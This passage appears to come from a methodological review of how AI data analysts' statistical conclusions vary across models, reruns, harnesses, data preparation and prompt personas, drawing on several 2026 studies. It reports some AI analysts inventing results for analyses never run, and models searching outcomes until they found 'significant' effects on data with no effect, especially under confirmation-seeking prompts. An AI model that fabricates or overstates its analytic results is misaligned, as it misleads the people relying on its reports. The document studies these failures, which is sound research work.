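The main comparison is between D and the other two terms, M and MD. If the hypothesis is true in some datasets and false in others, a large D means that conclusions change with the data, and in similar ways across models.

The method, called generalizability theory, comes from educational testing. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) demonstrates it on simulated scores for three models grading 120 short texts by language learners, with four wordings of the instructions and five runs of each. Each text corresponds to a dataset.

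| Source of variance in the scores | Share |
|---|---|
| text | 67.5% |
| model × text | 9.5% |
| run, with unexplained error | 6.7% |
| model | 4.8% |
| model × prompt × text | 4.5% |
| prompt | 3.3% |
| prompt × text | 3.2% |
| model × prompt | 0.5% |

Repeated runs of any one model and prompt agreed almost perfectly, with a reliability of 0.91 to 0.94 out of 1. Repeating runs cannot detect M or MD, because a model that scores a text unusually high or low does so in every run. The reliability of a single score fell to 0.74 when differences in how models and prompts ranked the texts counted as error. Five runs of the same model and prompt raised it to 0.78, while one run from each of three models raised it to 0.87. Kishore chose the variances, so these figures illustrate the method and are not evidence about real models.

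A user can apply the same reasoning to decide how to divide a fixed number of runs among models. If A to D are typical of a large population of models, the average verdict of k models with n runs each has a variance of 0.05/k + 0.20/(kn) around the population's average. Twelve runs of one model give a standard deviation of 26 percentage points, three runs each of four models give 17 points, and single runs of twelve models give 14 points. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that language models recommend, uses a similar formula to decide whether an audit needs more runs or more models. However, the variances it reports come from a simpler calculation that treats each pairing of model and prompt as one unit, so they don't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the prompt.

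All this assumes that the prompts are interchangeable. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires the variants to keep the task and answer format constant and measure the same thing. A prompt that changes the estimand is a different question, and counting it as a variant would inflate P. The same paper treats the model as a fixed choice, and averaging over more runs and prompts can't reduce the influence of that choice. Kishore allows models to be treated as either fixed or a sample, depending on the claim. A user who wants to know what any capable model would conclude should treat them as a sample. A user who only ever uses these three models can treat them as fixed. In the simulated example, this raises the reliability of the full design from 0.93 to 0.98, but the claim then covers only those three models.

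### What one dataset cannot show

With only one dataset, the effect of the data (D) can't be separated from the overall average, and the effect of the model (M) can't be separated from the model-data interaction (MD). Suppose an experimenter gives models A to D a second version of their data with the effect being tested removed. The support rates on the original data are compatible with two very different outcomes on the second version.

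| Model | Original data | Effect removed, if verdicts ignore the data | Effect removed, if verdicts follow the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 8% |
| B | 60% | 55% | 6% |
| C | 40% | 35% | 4% |
| D | 20% | 15% | 2% |

If verdicts barely depend on the data, removing the effect lowers support by 5 points in every model and leaves A and D 60 points apart. Across both versions of the data, the data account for 0.3% of the variance and the model for 20%. If verdicts depend strongly on the data, removing the effect lowers support by 45 points on average and leaves the models within 6 points of one another. The data account for 25% of the variance, the model for 8% and the interaction for 5%. A and D would still disagree about the original data, but apparently because their thresholds for evidence differ, and a stronger effect might bring them into agreement. An experimenter with only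 the original data would see the same support rates of 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% in both cases.

Real experiments suggest that the interaction between model and data can be substantial. Bertran and colleagues found that the models' support rates could diverge widely on the red-card data and the programming trial, but stayed closer together on the election surveys. Each dataset came with its own hypothesis and estimand, though, so the difference may come from the question as much as from the data.

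In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) use the law of total variance to make a related distinction, between the effect of the data and the effect of the path of analysis. One term is the sampling variance of an estimate when the analysis is fixed. The other is the variance between analyses after averaging each one's estimate over all the datasets that chance could have produced. They collected 4,392 analyses of the immigration data, each of which had passed an AI reviewer. The central 95% of the estimates spanned 0.040, about 2.8 times the average width of a single analysis's 95% confidence interval (0.014).

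A spread measured on one dataset overestimates the second term, because it includes differences in how analyses react to chance features of that dataset. The excess is probably small here. Even if every analysis had entirely separate sampling error, the ratio would fall only to about 2.7 by rough arithmetic. A more important limit is that all the analyses came from one model, which was given personas for and against immigration as well as a neutral one. The ratio therefore measures how much the choice of analysis can matter on this question, but not how much the choice of model does.

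### Shuffled, planted and resampled data

Experimenters can create the missing datasets. The simplest way is to shuffle the data, as with the labels "new" and "old" in the shop example, so that any remaining association is accidental. An analyst who runs one valid two-sided test at the 0.05 threshold should then find support for a hypothesis with a stated direction about 2.5% of the time. If models still differ widely on many such datasets, a real effect can't explain the difference.

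Shuffling has to preserve the structure of the data. In the immigration survey, everyone in a country shares the same immigration figure, so Miao and colleagues moved the figures between roughly 107 combinations of country and survey year, and left the answers and control variables in place. The gap between analysts with opposite personas shrank from 0.020 to 0.008. Shuffling can make a country's immigrant share jump between surveys, which an attentive analyst could notice. A single shuffled dataset also has accidental patterns that several analysts may all find, so an experimenter needs many shuffles to estimate a false-positive rate.

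Randomised trials are easier to shuffle because the original assignment was random. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) randomly reassigned the treatment in two published economics trials and added a fictitious treatment to the data of a third study, making 34 new datasets from each of the three studies. They asked GPT-6-Luna for one compelling, defensible finding per dataset, and it reported a significant result in 97% of the 102 datasets.

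They also simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant finding 54% of the time, GPT-6.1-Sol 88% and GPT-6-Luna 98%. The data included nine outcomes at two dates. If those 18 outcomes were independent, an analyst who tested each once and reported the best would find a significant result in about 60% of the datasets (1 − 0.95¹⁸). GPT-6-Luna must have searched more widely, for example by trying subgroups or different regressions. These rates apply when a model is asked for a striking result, and it would have much less to choose from if asked to test one named outcome.

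Shuffled data can show that an analyst finds effects that aren't there, but a model that never finds an effect would pass this test perfectly. Planting a known effect in the data tests whether the model can detect one. Gunsilius and colleagues made the simulated programme raise employment after a year by 6.2 or 9.6 percentage points, with knock-on effects on hours, earnings and training, and gave GPT-6-Luna the same request. They also ran the model's code on thousands of new datasets with the same true effect.

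| True effect on employment | Finding reported as significant | Chosen outcome really affected | Same analysis significant on fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 98% | none to find | 4–6% |
| +6.2 points | 100% | 88% | 68% |
| +9.6 points | 100% | 99% | 98% |

The experimenter has to decide which part of a conclusion should respond to the data before comparing that response with the spread between models. Planting a sizeable effect changed how often the analyst reported a significant finding by 2 points, while changing the model changed it by up to 44 points on data with no effect. By that measure, the conclusion depends almost entirely on the model. But the analyst's choice of outcome followed the data closely. Only four of the 18 outcomes were affected, so an analyst choosing at random would have picked one of them 22% of the time. A full comparison would also need planted effects for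 every model, and the runs with planted effects used only one model.

Planted effects can also reveal errors that all models share, which a variance decomposition can't detect. Kishore built such an error into the simulated scores by making every model's scores rise more with text length than the human graders' scores did. The checks of reliability and of agreement with the human graders still gave good results. The bias appeared only when Kishore compared the gap between model and human scores with the length of the texts.

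Resampling changes the sample but keeps whatever effect the real data contain. If an analyst's conclusion changes from one resample to the next, some of the uncertainty comes from the data. The experimenter can compare that variation with the spread between models on the same resamples. Gunsilius and colleagues reran their analysts on random subsamples, mainly to correct p-values. For the immigration data, they drew 16 of the 46 countries and kept every respondent in each, because immigration varies between countries, not between respondents in the same country.

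Subsamples exaggerate the uncertainty. With a tenth of the participants, standard errors are about three times as large, so verdicts will vary more than between full-sized samples. Drawing a full-sized sample with replacement avoids this but creates duplicate records, which a careful analyst may delete. AI analysts do notice signs that a dataset has been altered. In early trials by Gunsilius and colleagues, the AI analysts saw that the codebook described a larger dataset than the one they had, and spent part of the analysis trying to reconcile the two. The researchers then adjusted the codebook's numbers for every subsample.

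### Too few models

Experiments with thousands of runs may include only two or four models, and the number of models limits how well we can estimate the variance between them. If the models' true averages are independent draws from a normal distribution, the 95% interval for their standard deviation depends only on the estimate and the number of models.

| Number of models | 95% interval, as a multiple of the estimated standard deviation |
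|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 to 32 |
| 4 | 0.57 to 3.7 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 |

With four models, the true spread could be anywhere from just over half the estimate to nearly four times the estimate. Kishore's interval for three models is even wider, from about a quarter of the estimated variance to more than fifty times it. More runs of the same models don't narrow these intervals, because they already assume that each model's average is known exactly.

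The intervals are only a rough guide for support rates. If we treat models A to D as a sample from a larger population, the estimated standard deviation is 26 points and the interval's upper limit is 3.7 times that, or 96 points, but rates between 0 and 100% can't have a standard deviation above 50 points. The intervals also assume that the models are independent draws, which is doubtful. Bertran and colleagues used two Claude and two Qwen models, and two models from one developer probably resemble each other more than two random draws would.

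Alizadeh and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they tried to explain differences between human teams in the immigration project. Fifteen recorded decisions explained 20% of the variance among 71 teams but about 81% in a random subsample of 20, because a regression with nearly as many decisions as teams can fit almost any set of results. Alizadeh and colleagues had only 20 runs of each AI analyst, so any explanation of the differences between those runs deserves the same suspicion.

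An experimenter can avoid the problem by making claims only about the models tested. The study by Gao and Xiao can measure the difference between Sonnet and Opus fairly well with 100 runs of one and 50 of the other, but that difference gives almost no information about how far a third model would differ.

Even for a fixed set of models, observed averages differ more than true ones because each observed average still contains run-to-run noise. With n runs per model, the expected variance of the observed averages is the between-model variance plus the run-to-run variance divided by n. For models A to D with ten runs each, that is 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07, so failing to subtract the noise would overstate the between-model variance by 40%. The gap between the highest and lowest averages is especially misleading. Four identical models that each support a hypothesis half the time would show an average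 gap of about 33 percentage points after ten runs each. After 30 runs each, roughly the number Bertran and colleagues had for each combination, the gap would still be about 19 points.

### Threats to a clean comparison

The calculations assume that every run is a genuine, independent analysis and that the models differ in nothing else. Researchers have documented cases where each assumption fails.

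A model may already know the published answer, and some of Bertran and colleagues' pilot runs recited the red-card findings. Recall makes runs agree with one another, which can be mistaken for reliability, and it makes the model look insensitive to the data. Bertran and colleagues therefore included two less familiar datasets and reversed the hypothesis of the programming trial. Alizadeh and colleagues had three assistants remove titles and authors' names from their materials, then gave Claude Code the original papers and told it to look for anything the assistants had missed. It found names in file paths and links. In the immigration experiment, however, they allowed web searches and relied on an instruction not to consult earlier results. Gunsilius and colleagues disguised their three published studies, then searched the logs of all 24,542 sessions for titles and authors and found none.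 A log search can't catch a model that recognises a study without mentioning it. Shuffling the data is a better test, because a model that is reciting the published answer will still give it.

A model may also invent its results. In some pilot runs by Bertran and colleagues, models confidently reported analyses they had never done. In the main experiment, an AI reviewer read every transcript and excluded runs with invented output or other serious faults. It rejected 18% of the runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, 26% by Qwen3 235B, 28% by Claude Haiku 4.5 and 48% by Qwen3 Coder. Uneven exclusion can create or hide a difference between models. Suppose two models each support the hypothesis in 60% of their remaining runs. If the reviewer excluded 18% of the first model's runs and 48% of the second's, the rate over all runs could be anywhere from 49% to 67% for the first and from 31% to 79% for the second.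 The reviewer was also Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model with the lowest exclusion rate. Sonnet may have done better work, but that would be easier to believe if the reviewer had come from another developer. Bertran and colleagues report results with and without the excluded runs, so readers can at least see how much the results depend on the screening.

Runs may not be independent if AI analysts can copy from one another. After a trial in which analysts read one another's reports, Gao and Xiao gave each analyst a sealed container with a private workspace and read-only access to the data. Copying shrinks the variance between runs, and twenty runs that follow the same report carry little more information than one. If analysts copy only from others running the same model, the share of variance between models also rises, even though the models haven't changed.

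Finally, a difference between harnesses can look like a difference between models. Alizadeh and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code with GPT-5.5 in Codex, each developer's own harness. Claude Code fitted about 53 statistical models per run and Codex about 18, but the experiment can't show whether the difference comes from the language model, the tools, the standing instructions or the effort setting, which has no common scale across the two products. Miao and colleagues changed both the model and the harness when they repeated their persona experiment with GPT-5.4 in Codex. They found similar gaps, which supports their view that the effect isn't peculiar to one system. If the gaps had disappeared, they couldn't have told which change was responsible.

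Running every model in the same harness, as Bertran and colleagues did, removes this ambiguity but may favour whichever model suits that harness best. Running every model in every harness, with the harness as another factor in the crossed design, would separate the effect of the model from that of the harness.

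## What different models, and repeated runs of one model, conclude from the same data

The effect of switching models, compared with rerunning the same one, varies greatly from one analytic choice to the next. Gao and Xiao's trading experiment shows this in the most detail, with 100 runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 of Claude Opus 4.6 in the same harness. Each analyst worked alone in the first stage, then revised its work after reviews and after seeing the others' best reports.

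### Six questions about one fund

The fund was SPY, which tracks the S&P 500 share index, and the data covered 2015 to 2024 in about seven billion rows. For each of six questions about how trading in the fund had changed, the analyst had to propose a measure, estimate its average change per year, test whether that change differed from zero and write up the result. A typical run took 53 minutes and cost about three dollars. Some analysts reported raw changes and others growth rates, so Gao and Xiao had another AI agent read each analyst's code and convert the estimates to per cent per year.

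| What changed? | Median (% a year) | Interquartile range | Main fork | Variance it explains | Interquartile range within each option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.06 | 2.43 | autocorrelation or variance ratio | 16% | 1.45 to 2.73 |
| Quoted spread | −6.21 | 0.43 | logarithms or raw values | 88% | 0.003 to 0.11 |
| Realised spread | +4.75 | 5.28 | how to weight trades | 14% | 1.26 to 3.26 |
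| Trading volume | +5.84 | 10.69 | dollars or shares | 95% | 0.11 to 0.25 |
| Volatility | +3.08 | 0.54 | logarithms or raw values | 21% | 0.005 to 0.12 |
| Price impact | −10.31 | 10.34 | which measure of impact | 62% | 1.35 to 2.59 (leaving out a rare third measure) |

The quoted spread is the gap between the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell and the highest at which anyone offers to buy. The realised spread is the part of the trading cost that goes to whoever made the offer as profit. Price impact is how far trades move the price.

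The standard errors that the analysts reported leave out most of the variation between their estimates. Gao and Xiao found that the interquartile range of the estimates was more than three times the median standard error for four of the six questions, and 15 times in the most extreme case. Much of the spread comes from a few identifiable choices. The same was true when Bertran and colleagues gave AI analysts election surveys and got estimates that differed even in sign.

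The analysts agreed closely about the quoted spread, which the instructions defined. They also agreed about volatility once Gao and Xiao separated the analysts who used logarithms from those who didn't, with the middle half of the estimates in each group nearly identical. That choice still explains only 21% of the variance in volatility estimates, presumably because a few outliers inflate the variance but don't affect the interquartile range.

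Defining a measure did not always produce agreement. The instructions described the realised spread as a comparison between the price of a trade and the midpoint of the quoted prices "some time after the trade", but did not specify how long after, or whether a trade of 10,000 shares should count for more than a trade of ten. The weighting of trades explains 14% of the variance, more than any other fork Gao and Xiao report for this question. The waiting time may account for some of the rest.

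Market efficiency is more abstract. In an efficient market, past price changes should not help anyone predict the next one. Some analysts measured autocorrelation, which is positive if rises tend to follow rises and negative if falls tend to follow rises. Others used a variance ratio, which compares price movements over longer and shorter intervals and equals one if successive movements are unrelated.

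Analysts who chose autocorrelation also had to decide whether to take the absolute value of the daily figure, which was negative on roughly a third of days. Absolute values measure how far each day departs from zero, while signed values let positive and negative days cancel out. The median estimate was +1.6% a year with absolute values and −0.6% with signed ones. Absolute values seem closer to the question, because a departure in either direction makes prices predictable, but they also count noise in the daily figures as inefficiency.

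### Did trading volume rise or fall?

Ninety analysts measured trading volume in dollars and found that it had grown by about 6.1% a year, while the other sixty measured it in shares and found that it had shrunk by about 4.6% a year. All 150 results were statistically significant.

This fork alone is enough to produce almost the entire spread. If 60% of the estimates are +6.1 and 40% are −4.6, their average is 0.6 × 6.1 − 0.4 × 4.6 = 1.8, and their standard deviation is

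(6.1 + 4.6) × √(0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 5.2 percentage points.

The average of 1.8% is not typical of either group. The interquartile range was only 0.25 points among the analysts who counted dollars and 0.11 among those who counted shares.

The two groups disagree about what "volume" means, and so about the estimand, not about what happened in the market. SPY's share price more than doubled over the decade, so the number of shares traded could fall while their total value rose, and both estimates can be correct. Which one a reader needs depends on whether they want to know how much money flows through the fund or how many shares change hands.

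That is little help to a reader who sees one report and remembers only that volume rose or fell. The reports did have to include the formula for each measure, so a careful reader could have spotted the issue. The task also contributed to the problem, because the results file had to contain exactly one row per question, so an analyst who noticed both meanings still had to pick one. With a freer format, some of the 150 might have answered that dollar volume rose and share volume fell.

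### The habits of Sonnet, Opus and Codex

Sonnet and Opus differed sharply in some of their choices. To measure efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet analysts used autocorrelation, while all 50 Opus analysts used variance ratios. Gao and Xiao call these stable preferences "empirical styles". We can calculate from these percentages how often two runs of the same model, or of different models, would use different measures.

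| Choice | Sonnet | Opus | Two Sonnet runs differ | Two Opus runs differ | One run of each differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency: autocorrelation | 87% | 0% | 23% | 0% | 87% |
| Quoted spread: logarithms | 10% | 86% | 18% | 24% | 79% |
| Realised spread: all trades count equally | 79% | 18% | 33% | 30% | 69% |
| Volume: dollars | 50% | 80% | 50% | 32% | 50% |
| Price impact: effect of individual trades | 47% | 74% | 55% | 38% | 53% |

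For efficiency and the two spreads, switching models changes the analysis far more often than rerunning the same model does. For volume, a Sonnet run and an Opus run differ half the time, but so do two Sonnet runs. A Sonnet user would probably have discovered the conflicts over volume and price impact by repeating the analysis a few times, without trying another model.

A model's strong preference for one method does not necessarily change the answer. The median efficiency estimate was −0.33% a year with autocorrelation and −0.05% with variance ratios, both close to zero. But Sonnet had no preference between measuring volume in dollars and in shares, and that choice reversed the conclusion about volume.

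Gao and Xiao later gave the same task to 35 analysts running on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex, in the Codex harness. The median estimate for the quoted spread was −6.2% a year, the same as Claude's, and for volatility it was +2.9%, against Claude's +3.1%. Some of the same differences between methods reappeared. The median estimate of growth in the realised spread was 6.0% a year when analysts counted all trades equally and 2.3% when they weighted trades by volume. The medians for absolute and signed autocorrelation were again on opposite sides of zero, although only four Codex analysts kept the signs.

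However, 34 of the 35 analysts measured volume in shares. The interquartile range fell from 10.7 to 1.7 points. The one analyst who used dollars found growth of 5.8% a year, close to the Claude figure.

Repeated runs of one model can agree because the question is clear or because the model tends to use the same measure. Someone who had only the Codex results could easily conclude that the question about volume has one clear answer. At these rates, five Codex runs would have about a 13% chance of including even one dollar-based estimate, whereas five Sonnet runs would have a 94% chance of including both measures. One Opus run and one Codex run would use different measures 78% of the time. The change of harness may have contributed to the Codex analysts' tendency to use the same measure.

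### Small differences in data preparation

The market data came in a consistent format, and the forks with the largest effects were mostly about what to measure. Messier records give analysts more opportunities to diverge before they estimate anything. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander used 3,718 records of public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick, held in twelve yearly files with inconsistent names and missing entries. They asked models to write code for five steps:

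1. combine the files
2. mark every reappointment of the same person to the same post
3. calculate a reappointment rate for each organisation and year
4. regress that rate on the number of appointments
5. draw a chart

Cui and Alexander tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro. In each run, the model either wrote one script for the whole task or answered five prompts in turn, writing a separate script for each step. They ran each combination of model and method ten times at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1), for 480 runs in all. GPT-5-mini does not accept a custom temperature, so all of its runs used the default of 1.

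A model gives each possible next piece of text *i* a score zᵢ and picks it with a probability proportional to exp(zᵢ/T), where T is the temperature. Lowering T makes the most likely piece even more likely. Suppose a model has only two plausible ways to continue a script, deleting rows with missing values or keeping them, and at a temperature of 1 it deletes them 60% of the time. At 0.7 it deletes them 64% of the time, and at 0.3, 79%. At zero it should always delete them, so the user would no longer see the other option, even though it is just as defensible as before.

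Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee identical output. One reason is that small rounding differences in the hardware can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely, and the rest of the script may then change too. Cui and Alexander found that results differed between runs at temperature zero, and some differences affected the conclusion.

Some of the largest differences between models were in whether the code worked at all. Gemini 3 Flash completed every run when it wrote a single script and none when it worked in five steps, because the second script always mishandled the file path and the later steps could not run. Temperature had no consistent relationship with completion.

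Among the runs that finished, the output matched a human analyst's least often in the second and third steps, where the models identified and counted reappointments. The regression caused relatively little trouble. Some scripts left out files or read the years differently. Others sorted tied records in a different order, which changed which appointment counted as a person's first. About 1.5% of the records named no organisation, and the scripts differed in whether they kept these records when grouping. Keeping them as a separate group could add up to 12 rows to a regression with about 200. The most widely used Python library for such work drops them by default, so a script can exclude them without any explicit instruction to do so.

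The regression slopes fell into distinct clusters and varied in size and sign. Most were statistically indistinguishable from zero, as in the human analysis, but a few of the runs with a single script gave results that an analyst could have reported as significant. Nearly all of the models' reappointment rates that differed from the human analyst's were lower. Cui and Alexander do not treat the human analysis as the only correct one, so a different result is not necessarily a mistake.

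Their models wrote code in one pass, without running it or revising it after seeing the output. Galiani, López and Sosa (2026), in *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, measured the effect of this restriction by giving six models 40 statistical programming tasks. Allowing a model to run and revise its code raised the success rate from 84% to 97% and narrowed the differences between models. It removed almost all the loud failures, in which a script crashes or returns incomplete results, but only about half of the silent ones, in which a script runs normally but returns a wrong value.

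An agent that can run its code would usually fix a wrong file path, which produces an error message, but it could miss a badly sorted table, which doesn't. Repeating the New Brunswick experiment with agents would therefore probably reduce the differences in completion more than the differences in results.

Agents that can revise their code still diverge over undocumented data preparation. *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, a manuscript by Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues on the immigration experiment described earlier, also reports a test in which Claude Code and Codex tried to reproduce 72 published coefficients. Given the original code, both agents succeeded in all five of their runs, apart from one apparent misprint in the published table. Given only the methods section, they almost never matched the exact numbers, but Claude Code matched the direction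 and significance 69% of the time and Codex 78%. Adding the regression specification raised these rates to 93% and 98%.

Alizadeh and colleagues traced the remaining differences in sample size to four choices that the published study had not documented, such as how to treat a code for missing income. Different runs made different but reasonable choices, and their samples differed by up to about 1,000 respondents. In one condition, two of the five Codex runs reproduced nearly all the numbers and another two reproduced almost none.

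AI agents sometimes fail to reproduce a paper's findings even when they have its data and code. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), which covers 221 tasks from 54 papers, Claude Code got 93.4% of the tasks right and Codex 62.1%. Getting someone else's code to run takes technical skill and leaves little room for analytic judgement, so a gap this large suggests that some disagreement between AI analysts is due to technical failure.

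### Different routes, same verdict

In the main immigration experiment, Alizadeh and colleagues found that the two agents, Claude Code and Codex, worked quite differently but usually reached the same conclusion. Claude Code normally put the share of immigrants and the yearly inflow into the same regression, to estimate the effect of one while holding the other constant. Codex normally used separate regressions, on the grounds that the two measures are too closely related to combine. Each treated the other's default as a robustness check. Claude Code fitted between 14 and 107 statistical models per run, while three of the 20 Codex runs fitted only two.

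Yet only two of the 20 Claude Code runs and three of the 20 Codex runs concluded that immigration reduces support for social policy. At those rates, a Claude Code run and a Codex run would disagree 22% of the time, compared with 18% for two Claude Code runs and about 25% for two Codex runs. Twenty runs per agent give only rough estimates, but there is no sign that switching agents adds much to the disagreement between reruns of one agent. This makes sense if the true effect is close to zero, as the results from human teams suggest, because most reasonable analyses would then not support the hypothesis. Dollar volume and share volume, in contrast, did move in opposite directions.

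*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) separates these two kinds of stability. Outcome consistency is whether an agent gets the same result, success or failure, on repeated attempts, and trajectory consistency is whether it takes similar steps each time. The immigration runs reached fairly consistent verdicts through varied trajectories. High outcome consistency doesn't guarantee quality, since an agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent.

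Repeated runs can also agree on a conclusion but differ widely in a related estimate. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) includes a genetics task in which an AI agent had to find the part of the genome under selection and estimate the strength of that selection. In every run, the agent chose the location that the data indicated, even after the researchers swapped the labels. Its estimates of the strength ranged from 0.04 to 0.10 across runs on identical data. One run would be enough to find the location, but a prediction of how fast the variant will spread could be based on a figure two and a half times too large or too small.

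Answers to economists' questions vary similarly. Serafin Grundl compared GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks that involved estimating causal effects. Results varied substantially between individual runs, according to Grundl's abstract in Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026).

### Data with a known answer

Real data rarely show which of two conflicting analysts is right, so Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, created data with a known effect. They simulated five years of prices in six departments at each of 50 hospitals, 18 of which went through a merger. Over 5 to 24 months, the merger raised prices by 8% in cardiology, 10% in maternity and 7% in emergency care. It had no effect in the other three departments.

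Even here, more than one number is defensible. By the end of the period, the average increase across all six departments was 4.2%. An analysis that pools every department and every month after the merger gives only about 2%, because it includes months in which the effect was still building up. An analyst who reports 2% and one who reports 4.2% may both have worked correctly, since the first estimated the average effect over all the months after the merger and the second estimated the effect at the end.

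Allen and Peterson tested 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They ran each model 30 times with a neutral prompt, or 15 times for the Gemini models, which cost far more to run on this dataset. Newer models generally came closer to the true effects, and the pattern was similar when the researchers relabelled the hospitals as shops.

The researchers measure accuracy by averaging a model's error over the six departments. A model that wrongly reports no effect anywhere is off by (8 + 10 + 7 + 0 + 0 + 0)/6 = 4.2 points. If a model reports only the pooled estimate of 2%, the researchers apply that figure to every department, and the average error is (6 + 8 + 5 + 2 + 2 + 2)/6, which is also 4.2 points. Models score better if they work out which departments raised their prices, but a model that misses the effect entirely scores the same as one that correctly finds a modest average increase.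 A reader asking whether mergers raise prices would care most about that difference.

### Newer models

Developers release new models every few months, so the specific habits in these experiments may soon be out of date. The trading results don't show whether a later Opus would still choose variance ratios. The trend in Allen and Peterson's data suggests that better models should make fewer mistakes, although the newer models in that experiment also shifted further when the prompt hinted at a desired answer. Even a more capable model can't settle what someone means by "volume" through ability alone, but it might ask or report both figures.

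Newer models also do not improve in every respect. *DataTrace* (2026) tests whether AI agents can trace a fault in a dataset to its cause and support the diagnosis with evidence. Qwen3.5-35B, the newest model in one comparison, correctly diagnosed one type of fault 67% of the time but never supported the diagnosis with evidence. Some older Qwen models gave unsupported answers less often.

Recent models still differ widely in their conclusions, as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna did in the simulated employment trials by Gunsilius and colleagues.

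Gao and Xiao also compared newer models on a related task. They had Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 list possible analyses for ten published papers, judge which were valid, run a selection and count how many supported the published conclusion. They then repeated the procedure with GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the 334 options that appeared in both lists, the Claude models and GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same rating to 221 (66%). They agreed on 74% of options about estimation methods but only 60% of options about what to measure and whom to include.

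The two procedures led to the same overall reading of the published conclusion for six of the ten papers, and to very different readings for the other four.

| Paper | Analyses supporting the conclusion, Claude | Analyses supporting the conclusion, GPT-5.6 Sol | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 0% | how to calculate p-values |
| D (main outcome) | 78% | 0% | whether the data allow an informative p-value |
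| H | 0% | 38% | how to calculate p-values |
| I | 10% | 46% | GPT-5.6 Sol never proposed a control for differing trends between groups |

For paper D, the effect had the same direction as the published one in 99% of the Claude analyses and 92% of the GPT-5.6 Sol analyses. But GPT-5.6 Sol concluded that the treatment had been assigned to too few units for any p-value to be informative, so none of its analyses counted as support for the published finding.

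GPT-6 Astra, the newest model that Gao and Xiao used, then judged the options for four papers. On paper B, where textbooks give a settled answer about how to group the data when calculating standard errors, it agreed with both earlier procedures. On paper H, it chose the same method as GPT-5.6 Sol. On papers A and D, it declined to approve any p-value for the main result, and on A it rejected or questioned the methods that both earlier procedures had chosen. The newer model therefore did not settle the earlier disputes in favour of one established method. Gao and Xiao had selected A, D and H because the earlier models disagreed about them, so these results don't show how often the newest models disagree in general.

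## How instructions and stated beliefs shift the conclusion

Gao and Xiao gave all their AI analysts the same neutral instructions, but real users often add what they believe or what result they want. The manager who designed the new shop layout, for example, might say they are sure it works or ask the analyst to find evidence that it does. Researchers have tested both kinds of influence on AI analysts and found that requests for a particular kind of result changed conclusions much more reliably than stated beliefs did.

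### Five versions of the same request

Bertran and colleagues set their AI analysts three questions:

- Do referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players?
- Does AI assistance make programmers take longer over their tasks?
- Do people who watch more national television news show a tighter link between the ideology they profess and the policies they support?

The researchers fixed the estimand for each question, such as the adjusted difference in the risk of a red card. The analyst chose how to clean the data, which variables to control for and which statistical model to use, and then had to declare the hypothesis supported or not supported. Inconclusive evidence counted as "not supported".

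Each of the four models worked on each question under five personas:

- neutral, an expert statistician who values rigour and transparency
- sceptical, who suspects that the hypothesis is false and expects to disconfirm it unless the evidence is overwhelming
- enthusiastic, who is already convinced and needs this last result for a paper, but must stay honest about its strength
- confirmation-seeking, whose task is to find the strongest support that the data can defensibly yield
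- strongly confirmation-seeking, with added pressure to reach that result and to keep quiet about the purpose

Among runs that passed the AI reviewer's checks, those given the strongly confirmation-seeking persona supported the hypothesis more often than those given the sceptical one on every dataset. The gap was 34 percentage points on the election surveys, 66 points on the programming trial, and in between on the red-card data. Chance can't explain gaps this large. The researchers aimed for about 30 usable runs per combination, or 120 per persona on each dataset. With that many runs, the standard error of the gap is at most √(2 × 0.25/120), about 6.5 points.

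Most of the shift in conclusions came from the two confirmation-seeking personas. In the red-card and programming-trial analyses, sceptical and enthusiastic analysts had p-values similar to those of neutral analysts, while confirmation-seeking analysts had lower ones. Bertran and colleagues conclude that actively searching for support shifts results far more than expecting a particular result does. Their confirmation-seeking prompts also relaxed some of the usual statistical safeguards, so part of the shift came from analysts following a looser standard of evidence.

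Models given the same persona also reached different verdicts. These differences could be wide on the red cards and the programming trial and were smallest on the election surveys, where the persona also mattered least. Even there, p-values varied widely under every persona. The election question requires the analyst to build its own measures from decades of surveys, and rerunning the analysis may change the answer about as often as rewording the request does.

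The gaps would have been wider without screening, because the AI reviewer rejected more than half of the confirmation-seeking runs and only 21 to 23% of the others. The size of this difference depended on the model. The reviewer rejected between 3 and 8% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs under the three milder personas but 41% and 48% under the confirmation-seeking ones, so Sonnet's careful work under mild instructions was a poor guide to how it would behave when told to look for support. Claude Haiku 4.5's rejection rate rose less, from between 21 and 29% to 39% and 32%.

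### Opposed beliefs on four questions

Miao and colleagues gave their AI analysts beliefs without asking for any particular result. They chose four questions that divide human researchers: how immigration relates to support for social policy, whether coffee is good or bad for people, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance between two groups of gut bacteria influences body mass index. On immigration and coffee, one persona expected benefits and the other expected harm. On the other two questions, a believer expected an effect and a sceptic doubted it.

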